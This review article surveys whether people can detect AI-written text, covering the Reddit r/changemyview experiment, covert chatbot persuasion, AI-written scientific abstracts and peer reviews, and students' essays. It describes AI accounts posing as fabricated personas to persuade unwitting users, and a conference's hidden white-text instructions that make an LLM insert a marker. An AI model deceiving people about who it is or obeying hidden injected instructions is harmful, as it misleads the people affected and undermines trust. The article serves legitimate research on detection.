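All of these participants knew that some of the texts might be AI-written. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested people who had no such warning. They posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind.

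*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft report, describes how they produced the comments. LLMs wrote 16 replies to each new post, and another LLM chose the best one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the reply, and an account then posted it, usually within minutes but sometimes up to three hours later. The researchers assigned posts at random to three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. Personalised replies also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, which an LLM guessed from their earlier posts. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that earned deltas.

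The personalised AI comments earned deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17%, and those from the model trained to sound like the forum's members 9%. Human comments earned them 3% of the time. Fitting in was probably not what made the AI comments persuasive, since the model trained to do so had the lowest rate of the three.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because the researchers randomised only the type of AI comment. The human figure averages all direct replies, including careless ones, but the two better AI methods also outscored about 96% or more of the forum's most successful regulars. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the posters or moderators had deleted the others. If people whose minds had not changed were more likely to delete their posts, the reported rates are too high.

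#### What users noticed

The draft states that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments" and cites this as confirmation that people find AI-written text hard to identify. Their silence is poor evidence of that, because nobody asked them what they thought.

The forum's rules may also have kept some users from voicing suspicions. When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, they expected members to wonder how to discuss fake accounts without breaking Rule 3, and explained that the rule did not apply to that discussion. They also wrote that Reddit had already removed some of the researchers' accounts for violating its terms of service, but did not say whether Reddit had recognised them as AI (CMV Mod Team, 2025, in *META*). The experiment therefore shows that AI-written comments could circulate for months without an open accusation, but not how often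 users recognised them as AI.

#### The ethical objections

The moderators mainly objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent, in a forum that bans undisclosed AI. Some comments were written as if by people who did not exist, including a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also objected that the researchers had compiled personal details about users. The university's ethics commission had approved "values based arguments", but according to the moderators, the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

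The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university formally warned the lead researcher but called the risks minimal and at first declined to oppose publication. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers later apologised, said they would not publish the results, and stopped using the data.

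The argument from importance is weaker because there was another way to study the question. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method doesn't deceive anyone, though it can't show how people respond in a live debate.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, who asked whether the forum as a whole could still serve its purpose if members could no longer trust that they were talking with people. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, argues that individual consent may not be enough when an experiment affects a whole community. It suggests consulting the community and prohibiting false identities.

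### Does the harm come from going unrecognised?

Whether it matters that AI wrote a post depends on what readers are relying on. A restaurant review is testimony, and it's worthless if nobody ate the meal. The same is true of a personal story about rape in a debate about sexual violence if nobody experienced it. Fake accounts can also make one person's opinion look like the opinion of many. These deceptions work only if readers believe there is a person behind the text.

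Arguments are different, because readers can assess the reasons no matter who wrote them. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies with labels that attributed them to AI or to a human expert. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points, and the labels made no difference, even though most participants believed the labels. If this holds more generally, recognising that an argument was written by AI would do little to stop people from being persuaded by it.

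A chatbot can also hide its purpose from people who know it is a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service and had American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

One group used a chatbot instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

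Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues calculated that, in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift is uncertain, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7.

The covert chatbot had a smaller effect partly because it rarely had a chance to argue its position on basic income. It brought up the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the difference, because even among people the covert arguments reached, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.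 The covert remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than people with the ordinary chatbot did, and they were less willing to recommend it. The perceived intent to persuade was much stronger in the open conversation. Participants there rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than others rated a chatbot that discussed autumn, but they still changed their minds.

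These results don't show that concealment makes arguments weaker, because the covert and open arguments also differed in length and directness, and no group received the long argument in concealed form. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, when it was probably strongest. In a side experiment about social media, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations had fallen to 0.101 three weeks later. The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they expect covert persuasion to work even less well on more divisive issues. But a company might achieve more by training a model to persuade instead of just changing its instructions.

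The participants always knew they were using a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much an account gains by passing for a person. To address hidden bias in chatbots without relying on users to notice it, Velez and colleagues propose that independent auditors send chatbots the same prompts over time and check whether the answers become more political. Auditors couldn't check an anonymous Reddit account this way unless they already suspected that an LLM was writing its comments.

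## Can peer reviewers, editors and authors tell AI-written manuscripts and reviews?

Peer reviewers should be harder to fool than people scrolling through social media, because their job is to read closely and critically. When researchers submit a manuscript to a scientific journal, an editor first decides whether to send it to a few experts in the field, called peer reviewers or referees. They report on its strengths and faults and recommend that the journal accept it, ask for changes or reject it. The editor then makes a decision and sends the reports to the authors. Large computer science conferences work in much the same way.

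Authors can use an LLM to write a manuscript, and reviewers can use one to write a report. Authors who use an LLM to write up a real study have still done the study, so the main danger with manuscripts is that the LLM invented some of the results or that there was no study at all. The danger with reports is that a reviewer can use an LLM to write one without reading the manuscript or thinking about it.

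Researchers have run many more experiments on whether people recognise AI-written manuscripts than on whether they recognise AI-written peer reviews. Most of the manuscript experiments use only abstracts, because these are short enough for a busy reviewer to judge dozens.

### Abstracts of invented and real studies

Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, ran one of the earliest experiments, using the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. They gave it the titles of 50 new papers from five leading medical journals and asked for an abstract for each. Without access to the papers, ChatGPT made up the results, though its patient numbers were usually believable. Four scientists judged 25 abstracts each. They recognised 34 of the 50 AI-written abstracts (68%) and wrongly flagged 7 of the 50 real ones (14%) as AI-written.

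That gives a d′ of about 1.55, far above the consulting managers' 0.13, although the four scientists found the task surprisingly difficult. They had some advantages. All four belonged to the research team, so they may have known ChatGPT's habits better than most people did at the time. Only 8 of the 50 AI-written abstracts used the headings that the relevant journal requires, which a regular reader might notice. The scientists also described the abstracts they suspected as vague and superficial, as a summary is likely to be when the study never took place.

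Casal and Kessler (2023), in *Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?*, found that linguists correctly identified the source of research abstracts only 38.9% of the time, though response bias may explain part of the low rate.

In *Association of reviewer experience with discriminating human-written versus ChatGPT-written abstracts*, Levin, Pareja and colleagues (2024) made up ten studies of gynaecological cancers and wrote an abstract for each. They then had ChatGPT write another abstract for each study from the same title and made-up results, so that reviewers could not use invented results as a clue. Thirty reviewers each judged all 20 abstracts. They answered "ChatGPT" in 139 of 300 judgements of ChatGPT's abstracts and in 139 of 300 judgements of the human ones, so their d′ was zero.

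Reviewers can fail to spot AI-written abstracts even when the results are invented. In *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard nearly the same prompt as Gao and colleagues had used, so the models had to invent results for papers on spine surgery. Eight specialists with more than ten years' experience, all of them journal reviewers, flagged 62 of 128 AI-written abstracts (48%) and 49 of 112 human ones (44%) as AI-written. Their d′ was about 0.12.

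Some readers did worse than guessing. In *A Study on Distinguishing ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Orthopaedic Abstracts by Reviewers*, three residents (doctors training in a specialty) and three professors flagged 17 of 66 AI-written abstracts and 35 of 60 human ones as AI-written, for a d′ of about −0.86. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so these readers may have noticed a real difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. One reader from outside orthopaedics got 16 of 21 right. But all seven judged the same 21 abstracts, so a few misleading ones could have lowered the orthopaedic readers' scores.

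### The *Stroke* essay contest

An essay gives reviewers more evidence to judge than an abstract does, because the writer has to build an argument. In 2024 the medical journal *Stroke* held a contest in which people wrote 22 persuasive essays and LLMs wrote 12, all on controversial questions in stroke care and research. *Reviewer Experience Detecting and Judging Human Versus Artificial Intelligence Content* (Silva, Khera and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. According to the peer-review newsletter Scalene (2024), the essays covered three topics and the LLMs were ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Bard and Meta's LLaMA-2.

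The judges were 38 members of the journal's editorial board, most of them neurologists who specialise in strokes. They didn't know who had written the essays. They rated each one for quality and persuasiveness, said whether a person or an AI had written it, and chose the best essay on each topic.

The experts identified the author correctly 50% of the time. If each essay was judged by about the same number of experts, someone who called every essay human would have scored 65%, so the experts must have mistaken a fair number of human essays for LLM ones. *Scientific Writing in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2025 follow-up by Khera and colleagues on the same 34 essays, reports that the experts misclassified 31.8% of the human essays. The detector GPTZero classified all 12 LLM essays and all but one of the human essays correctly, so the essays did contain differences that could reveal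 their source, which the experts failed to use.

The human and LLM essays received similar ratings overall, but the judges rated the LLM essays higher for composition. Bard's essays won "best in topic" most often. The judges were less likely to choose an essay as the best if they believed an AI had written it, so Bard presumably did well because many judges thought people had written its essays.

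After Silva and colleagues adjusted for other qualities of the essays and their authors, they found that judges were more likely to call persuasive essays AI-written (odds ratio 1.53, with a plausible range from 1.09 to 2.16). This counts against the idea that the judges simply attributed the essays they disliked to AI. The judges seem to have been suspicious of effective rhetoric, which is a problem for journals because a human author who argues well may lose credit for it. But the contest can't show how much suspecting AI lowers a judge's opinion of an essay, because nobody assigned the beliefs about authorship at random.

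### Three newer models in urology

All of these experiments used models that are now old. *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) tested three that were current in April 2026: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers chose 15 urology papers from 2025 and 2026 and gave each model the text of every paper without its title, authors or journal. They asked for a four-part abstract of 230 to 250 words, told the models not to invent any numbers, and used the first answer unedited. In the published abstracts, they changed only the headings, so that they matched. They ended up with four abstracts of each paper, or 60 in all.

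Eight urologists read all 60 abstracts in the same mixed order. For each abstract they answered "human", "AI" or "unsure", said how confident they were, and rated its quality and credibility. The main analysis leaves out the 14 of 480 answers that were "unsure".

| Who wrote the abstract | Share called AI-written | d′ | Accuracy this d′ would give without response bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 0.06 | 51% |
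| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 0.34 | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 0.49 | 60% |
| Human authors | 37.6% | | |

We calculated each d′ from the hit rate on that model's abstracts and the 37.6% false-alarm rate on human abstracts. The urologists could barely tell Claude's abstracts from human ones, but they had a modest ability to recognise GPT-5.5's.

Hack and colleagues instead compare accuracy on AI-written abstracts (49.3% for the three models together) with accuracy on human ones (62.4%), and find a significant difference (p = .011). This comparison mainly measures response bias. It can also obscure how well people detect individual models. The urologists called GPT-5.5's abstracts AI-written 19 percentage points more often than they did human ones. If we treat the answers as independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand. Yet accuracy on GPT-5.5's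 abstracts wasn't significantly different from accuracy on human ones, which could be misread as a failure to detect GPT-5.5.

Eight people gave all the answers, so the answers weren't fully independent. The estimate for Claude is also rough, since its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 points below the false-alarm rate to 15 points above it. Hack and colleagues found that leaving out one urologist changed which comparisons were significant.

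#### Confidence, agreement and clues

The urologists' confidence was not significantly related to their accuracy (p = .749). They were right in 61% of their most confident answers, about 50% of those at the next two confidence levels, and 67% of the nine answers at the lowest level. An editor therefore couldn't have identified the reliable judgements by asking the reviewers how sure they were.

Asking several reviewers wouldn't have helped much either. Hack and colleagues measured the urologists' agreement with Fleiss' kappa (κ), which is 1 when all readers give the same answers and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. They found a κ of −0.009. If the urologists had shared a mistaken idea of what AI-written text looks like, κ would have been well above zero. They seem to have relied on different clues, or on none. They could still have had a small ability to recognise GPT-5.5,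 because we estimate that hit rates as close together as those in the table would raise κ by only about 0.02.

The urologists may have recognized GPT-5.5's abstracts by how many numbers they contained. They averaged 66 numerical values, about twice as many as abstracts by Claude, Gemini or the human authors. GPT-5.5 was also the only model whose abstracts the urologists rated lower for quality than the human ones (3.21 vs. 3.52 out of 5). Claude and Gemini were within 0.04 points of the human average. Credibility ratings didn't differ significantly.

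That is a large change from the early days of ChatGPT. In *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, eight experts gave abstracts by a ChatGPT-based tool 4.72 points out of 10 and the real ones 8.09. The tool scored lower even though it had the full text of each paper.

Length was a clue in the experiment that it might not be in real submissions. Human abstracts ranged from 135 to 572 words and AI-written ones only from 241 to 377, so any abstract shorter or longer than the AI-written ones was human. But some people may have used an LLM to edit their own abstracts in 2025 or 2026, in which case a few of the false alarms were partly right.

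#### The ear, nose and throat study

Hack and colleagues also describe a parallel experiment in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine). Twenty clinicians judged abstracts written by people and by four LLMs, and were right 44.7% of the time. Claude was again among the models whose abstracts were most often taken for human, while xAI's Grok was by far the easiest to recognise. Unlike the readers in the other experiment, these clinicians misclassified human abstracts more often than AI-written ones.

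The urology paper calls this independent support for its finding about Claude. The two experiments used different readers and papers, but Hack led both and their designs were nearly identical, so they could share the same weaknesses. In both, the choice of model mattered, which makes a single figure for "AI-written abstracts" hard to interpret.

### Do experienced reviewers do better?

Only one of the eight urologists was a fully qualified specialist, and the other seven were residents. Journals normally choose more senior reviewers, so the result could understate how well those reviewers can identify AI-written text. The specialist was right 54.9% of the time and the residents 52.3%, but one specialist is too few to show whether seniority helps.

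In an experiment by Levin and colleagues, ten senior reviewers were right 60% of the time, while junior reviewers and residents were right 45% of the time. Reviewers with more publications also did better (a correlation of 0.61). The senior reviewers made 20 judgements each, which is enough to suggest that they have some real ability, with a plausible range of roughly 53% to 67%. That accuracy is still a weak basis for an accusation.

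Other studies found no benefit from seniority. The orthopaedic professors did no better than the residents. *Human-Written vs AI-Generated Texts in Orthopedic Academic Literature*, a 2024 study by Hakam and colleagues, used 25 abstracts: 5 written by people, 10 rewritten by LLMs and 10 composed by LLMs from scratch. According to Hack and colleagues, neither the reviewers nor detection software could reliably identify the AI-written abstracts, and the reviewers' seniority and specialty made no difference.

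Familiarity with AI may matter more. Levin and colleagues found that it was associated with higher accuracy, even after adjusting for seniority, and Silva and colleagues found the same for earlier experience with LLMs. This makes sense, because even many years of refereeing before 2022 would not have taught a reviewer how ChatGPT writes.

Reviewers also have to judge text that mixes human and AI writing. Hadan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Great AI Witch Hunt*, showed 17 experienced conference reviewers original abstracts, abstracts that Google's Gemini had paraphrased, and abstracts that Gemini had written with the human text as a reference. The reviewers struggled to tell them apart. They valued what they called a "human touch", such as subjective expressions, but could not reliably tell whether a person had written the texts that had it.

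### Closer to real peer review

In the experiments so far, reviewers were looking for AI-written text, and most of them read only abstracts. In *Artificial intelligence as author*, Öztürk, Karahan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an entire research article about predicting which patients survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital. They asked 14 people who had worked as journal reviewers or editors to evaluate it as they would a normal submission. The researchers told them only afterwards that GPT-4o had written it, and asked whether they had noticed.

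Eleven of the 14 had not. Even so, six of the 14 rejected the article outright when acting as editors, while six would have sent it on for review. When acting as peer reviewers, six recommended rejection and four recommended major revisions. A journal might therefore have rejected the article without anyone realising where it came from.

The experiment is valuable because the reviewers had no warning, but it used a single article and no human-written one for comparison. The three who said they had noticed could have been suspicious of every article they read, or persuaded themselves afterwards that they had noticed. With only 14 reviewers, the true share who would notice could plausibly be from 5% to 51%.

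Hack and colleagues also cite a test by Kresoja and colleagues at a large national cardiology congress, where ratings of AI-written abstracts did not differ significantly from ratings of human submissions. AI-written abstracts can therefore compete in a real selection process, but the test doesn't show whether reviewers could recognize them, because a reviewer can rate an abstract highly and still suspect that an LLM wrote it.

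#### A conference where reviewers could tell

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Evaluating science* (Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues, 2024), a field experiment at a 2023 meeting of researchers who study judgement and decision-making. ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, wrote 20 abstracts, one for each subfield. Researchers who had submitted abstracts reviewed others' in their area of expertise, and 217 of them agreed to review an extra one by ChatGPT. They knew that one of their four abstracts was AI-written but not which one.

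The reviewers rated how likely it was that an AI had written each abstract, on a scale from 0 to 10. They rated the AI-written abstracts 4.15 points higher than the human ones, or roughly one and a half standard deviations. GPT-4, which the researchers also tried as a reviewer, gave both kinds nearly the same rating. GPTZero told them apart better than the human reviewers did.

These reviewers had more clues than the urologists. ChatGPT had to make up an entire study from only the name of a subfield and instructions about length and content. The reviewers rated the quality of the made-up research 2.79 points out of 10 lower than that of real submissions, so many of them probably recognised weak or implausible research rather than the style of an LLM. They also knew that exactly one of the four abstracts was AI-written, which helps a reader in the same way as the pair format.

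This makes the result less surprising, but it still matters because invented studies are the most harmful kind of AI-written manuscript, and experts in the subject may be able to stop some of them by judging the research. But GPT-3.5 was a weak model by today's standards, and the spine specialists in Kim and colleagues' study failed even against models of that generation.

Editors have also done somewhat better than chance with longer texts. In *Artificial intelligence generated editorials in radiology* (2025), they classified 58% of articles correctly when they judged one at a time and 70% when they could compare two.

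### Can anyone recognise an AI-written report?

Much less is known about reviewers' reports. Experiments that test whether editors or authors can recognise AI-written reports are hard to find, and studies of abstracts are a poor substitute because a report contains opinions and advice instead of a summary. An editor usually has other reports on the same manuscript for comparison, and the authors can tell whether a criticism fits their work, so either might notice a report that could apply to almost any paper.

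*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 reports by people and GPT-4o on five papers submitted to an AI conference. The human reports usually pointed to particular sections, tables or results, and often named earlier work that the paper had overlooked. GPT-4o's reports never referred to specific related work, and most repeated similar general criticisms that the human reviewers of the same paper had not made. These differences might help an editor recognize an AI-written review, but the researchers knew which reports were which, so the study doesn't show that an editor would use these clues correctly.

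Those clues may also be disappearing. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, collected 134 reports by well-paid experts on 124 papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers. Judges, including former journal editors, preferred Claude's reports without knowing which were which. Claude's reports contained no invented sources, and their share of incorrect claims was about a third of that in the human reports. If this holds for ordinary submissions, editors can no longer expect an AI-written report to be vague or careless.

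*AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 77 human-written reports with 41 by LLMs on 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal. Two editors who didn't know the sources gave the AI-written reports an average of 13.2 points out of 14 for quality, and the human ones 11.4. The editors weren't asked to identify the author, and two investigators had deliberately made that difficult by rewriting every report to fit one template, removing bullet points, numbered lists, formulaic openings and headings such as "Strengths/Weaknesses". A reviewer who pastes an LLM's answer into a journal's form would leave such features in place, so editors might recognise some real AI-written reports by their layout.

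### What software can detect in reports

Little is known about how well human readers recognize AI-written reports, so most of the evidence concerns detectors. Yu and colleagues built the largest collection of reports for testing detectors and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It contains 788,984 reports on papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, another leading AI conference. According to the paper's breakdown, people wrote half of the reports and five LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the rest, although the abstract describes all of them as AI-written. In the main tests, all the human-written reports dated from before the release of ChatGPT.

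Researchers tested 18 freely available detectors, setting each to flag very few reviews written by people, since a false accusation can damage a volunteer reviewer's reputation. The best detector, Binoculars, caught 45% of GPT-4o's reviews when the target false-alarm rate was 1%, but only 17% when the target was 0.1%.

Yu and colleagues got better results by using the manuscript. Their method, Anchor, has an LLM write a report on the paper, converts both that report and the reviewer's into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and flags the reviewer's report if the two are very similar. Anchor caught 89% of GPT-4o's reports at a target false positive rate of 1%, and 64% at 0.1%. At the 1% target, it caught only 19% of reports that an LLM had expanded from a person's bullet points. Yu and colleagues consider this acceptable because the ideas in such reports still come from a person.

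Commercial detectors are more accurate. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested two of them on reports that LLMs had written without human input. Pangram identified 98.3% and GPTZero 95.8%. Pangram flagged none of the fully human reports, and GPTZero flagged 1%. Those human reports dated from 2013 to 2017 and may have been in the detectors' training data, so the false-alarm rates on new reports could be higher.

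#### The problem of polished reports

Many journals and conferences allow reviewers to use an LLM to correct grammar and improve wording, but not to supply the content. To enforce this rule, they have to distinguish human reports polished by an LLM from reports written by one. Saha and colleagues told LLMs to polish old human reports while keeping the content unchanged, and discarded any version more than a quarter longer than the original. Pangram still labelled 3.1% of the polished reports "AI", and GPTZero 3.4%, although both programs could have returned "mixed".

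NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reports in 2025. If reviewers had polished all of them in this way, a 3% rate would have led to about 2,250 false accusations. The true number would be lower because not everyone uses an LLM, but a conference still couldn't treat the label as proof of misconduct.

Reviewers can also break the rule by accident when they use an LLM to polish a report. When Saha and colleagues gave the LLM the manuscript as well, or left out the instruction to preserve the content, it sometimes added new points. Pangram labelled around 20% of the reports polished in these ways as "AI".

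A complete ban on LLMs avoids the need to distinguish polishing from composing, but detectors can't fully enforce one either. Pangram classified 74.7% of the polished reports as human, so a reviewer who broke a ban only to improve the grammar would usually go undetected, though this is also the least harmful way to break it.

ICML, another large AI conference, tried a method in 2026 that doesn't depend on recognising style. Saha and colleagues describe how the organisers hid instructions in white text in the manuscripts. An LLM given the file would follow them and put a secret marker in its review, which the organisers could check for with a known, low risk of error. The method should not flag reviewers who give an LLM only their own draft to polish, because the LLM doesn't receive the hidden text.

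### How many conference reports are AI-written?

Estimates of AI use in peer review measure different things. Liang and colleagues, whom Saha and colleagues cite, estimated that LLMs had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reports for four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites another analysis that found at least 15.8% of reports for one ICLR conference were AI-assisted. The company behind Pangram announced that 21% of the reports for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated.

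Saha and colleagues doubt the 21% figure because Pangram also labels many mixed reports "AI". In their own results, Pangram gave that label to more than 90% of the reports in which an LLM had expanded a person's main points, so reports of this kind could have inflated the figure. Careful polishing could not have done so, because Pangram would have flagged only about 3% of the reports even if every reviewer had polished a human draft. The figure may therefore be roughly right as an estimate of how many reports an LLM worded, but too high as an estimate of how many contained no person's ideas.

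*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026, which had more than 17,000 reviewers. Some reviewers were banned from using LLMs and others were allowed limited help, and the organisers assigned these rules at random for a subset of papers and reviewers. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used an LLM, and 36.5% of those allowed limited help reported at least one use that the rules explicitly prohibited. Only 1,486 people answered the survey, and those who broke the rules may have been less willing to take part or to admit it.

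It is less clear whether using AI to write reviews changes which papers get accepted. The ICLR analysis cited in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* found that scores in AI-assisted reports were about 0.14 points higher than in human reports on the same papers, and that AI-assisted reports raised the probability of acceptance by 3.1%. Yu and colleagues also found that LLMs gave papers higher marks than people did, even though the researchers had told the LLMs the human reviewers' decisions. In the cardiology experiment, by contrast, every AI-written report recommended major revision or rejection, while 9 of the 77 human reports recommended acceptance or minor changes. How lenient an LLM is probably depends on the model and its instructions.

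At ICML, the rule reviewers were given had almost no effect on papers' scores or final decisions, though reports written under the permissive rule were 5.5% to 7% longer. This doesn't show that AI-written reports are harmless, because the two groups may have differed much less in their actual use of LLMs than in their rules. Many reviewers used LLMs despite the ban, and some who were allowed to use them may not have.

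## Can teachers tell a student's essay from one written by ChatGPT?

Teachers read many texts by students of the same age on the same subjects, so they know which mistakes students tend to make and how much a student can write in half an hour. That should help them notice an essay that no student wrote. But a teacher's misjudgment can do more harm than an editor's or a recruiter's, because a student wrongly accused of cheating may fail a course and has no easy way to prove their innocence.

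Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, asked 89 trainee teachers and then 200 experienced ones to tell ChatGPT's essays from students' essays. The trainees could not. The experienced teachers did somewhat better than chance, but only with good essays, and they leaned heavily towards answering "student". The paper concludes that neither group could identify ChatGPT's essays, which overstates how badly the experienced teachers did.

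### Two weak essays and two good ones

The student essays came from a large collection written by 11th-grade pupils who were learning English as a foreign language at academic secondary schools in Germany and Switzerland. The pupils had 30 minutes, with no preparation or reference works, to argue for or against the claim that a teacher's ability to get on well with students matters more than thorough knowledge of the subject.

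The question comes from the TOEFL, an international test of English for non-native speakers. Examiners score TOEFL essays from 0 to 5 using a rubric with descriptors, which are short statements of what an essay at each level is like, including its weaknesses. For the first experiment, the researchers picked one weak essay with a score of 2 and one good essay with a score of 4. They considered only essays for which two human raters and a scoring program had agreed on the score.

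They then asked ChatGPT to answer the same question, with the descriptors for a score of 2 or 4 in the prompt so that it would write like a learner at that level. A second scoring program checked that the two essays were at about the right levels. If ChatGPT had written as well as it could, teachers might have recognised its essays simply because the English was much better than a pupil's.

The trainees were master's students in education at a German university. They all judged the same four essays, and the researchers told them that an AI had written half. For each essay, the trainees said whether an AI had written it and how confident they were. They then saw the essays again and marked each one from 1 to 7 for language, structure, content and overall quality.

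For the second experiment, the researchers recruited teachers through the online panel Prolific. All were native English speakers, mostly from the UK and North America, and about 60% taught English. They also judged two essays by ChatGPT, the same ones as before, and two by students. This time a program drew the student essays at random from the collection, one with a score of 2 and one with a score of 4. The researchers told these teachers only that an AI had written some of the essays.

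### How often the teachers were right

| Readers and essays | ChatGPT's essays called "AI" | Students' essays called "AI" | Correct answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees, all essays | 45.1% | 46.3% | 49.4% | −0.03 |
| Experienced teachers, weak essays | 11.0% | 17.0% | 47.0% | −0.27 |
| Experienced teachers, good essays | 64.5% | 37.0% | 63.8% | 0.70 |
| Experienced teachers, all essays | 37.8% | 27.0% | 55.4% | 0.30 |

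The trainees did about as well as they would have by guessing. They correctly identified 45.1% of ChatGPT's essays and 53.7% of the students'. If we treat their answers as independent, their true overall accuracy could plausibly be from 44% to 55%.

The experienced teachers correctly identified only 37.8% of ChatGPT's essays but 73.0% of the students', mostly because they answered "student" about two thirds of the time. But they called ChatGPT's essays AI-written almost 11 percentage points more often than the students' essays. With 400 judgements of each kind of essay, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. The teachers therefore had a modest ability to tell the essays apart, which is obscured by the claim that they "could not identify" ChatGPT's.

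The teachers could tell the difference only when the essays were good. They were right 63.8% of the time with good essays, a highly significant improvement on guessing, and 47.0% of the time with weak ones, which is slightly worse than guessing but could be chance (p = .084). These figures are from the paper's table. The running text swaps them by mistake, as the significance tests match the table.

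Fleckenstein and colleagues also tested whether accuracy differed from 100%, and found that it did in both experiments. This test is a poor measure of whether teachers can detect AI, because even an accuracy of 95%, which would clearly show that they can, would differ significantly from 100% in an experiment of this size.

The experienced teachers' better result may not be due to their experience. The two groups also differed in native language. The researchers changed how they chose the student essays and what they told the readers about the share of AI-written ones, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which change improved the result.

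A bigger limitation is that both experiments used the same two ChatGPT essays. The hit rate of 64.5% comes from 200 teachers' responses to one good essay, and the 11.0% from their responses to one weak one. Testing more teachers would make these figures more precise but would not show whether other ChatGPT essays are equally easy or hard to recognise.

### The marks, and what they suggest about the guesses

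The experienced teachers gave ChatGPT's good essay higher marks than the students' good essays, and its weak essay lower marks than the students' weak ones. The paper reports the marks as regression coefficients, which imply these averages for overall quality on the seven-point scale:

| Essays | Marks from trainees | Marks from experienced teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Good, by ChatGPT | 5.4 | 5.9 |
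| Good, by students | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Weak, by students | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Weak, by ChatGPT | 3.3 | 2.6 |

A gain of 1.2 points for the good essay is large. A pupil who handed it in would probably have got a better grade than a classmate who wrote a good essay unaided. The experienced teachers' marks did not depend significantly on who they thought had written an essay. The trainees' marks depended on the combination of real and believed author. When trainees thought a student had written an essay, they marked it higher if ChatGPT had actually written it.

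The researchers had meant ChatGPT's essays to match the students' in quality, and the scoring program's results suggested that they did, but the teachers evidently disagreed. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that the two ChatGPT essays may have differed more from each other in quality than the randomly drawn student essays did. If so, the marks reflect these particular essays and don't show that teachers generally favour ChatGPT.

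The marks may also explain the teachers' guesses. The teachers called 51% of the good essays AI-written but only 14% of the weak ones, so they clearly associated AI with good writing. If they went only by quality, and suspected an essay more the better they thought it was, they would have suspected ChatGPT's good essay more often than the students' good essays, because they rated it higher, and its weak essay less often than the students' weak ones, because they rated it lower.

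The first table shows this pattern, with d′ positive for good essays and negative for weak ones. The teachers may therefore have been judging quality and been unable to recognise ChatGPT's style. The experiment can't confirm this, but if it is true, teachers would suspect any student who writes unusually well.

### How much is a teacher's suspicion worth?

Teachers in both experiments were overconfident. They rated their confidence on a six-step scale from 50% ("I guessed") to 100% ("very sure"). The trainees were about 77% confident on average but right 49% of the time, and the experienced teachers were about 80% confident but right 55% of the time. The scale exaggerates their overconfidence a little, because nobody could choose a figure below 50%, so people who are guessing will look overconfident unless they all choose the lowest step.

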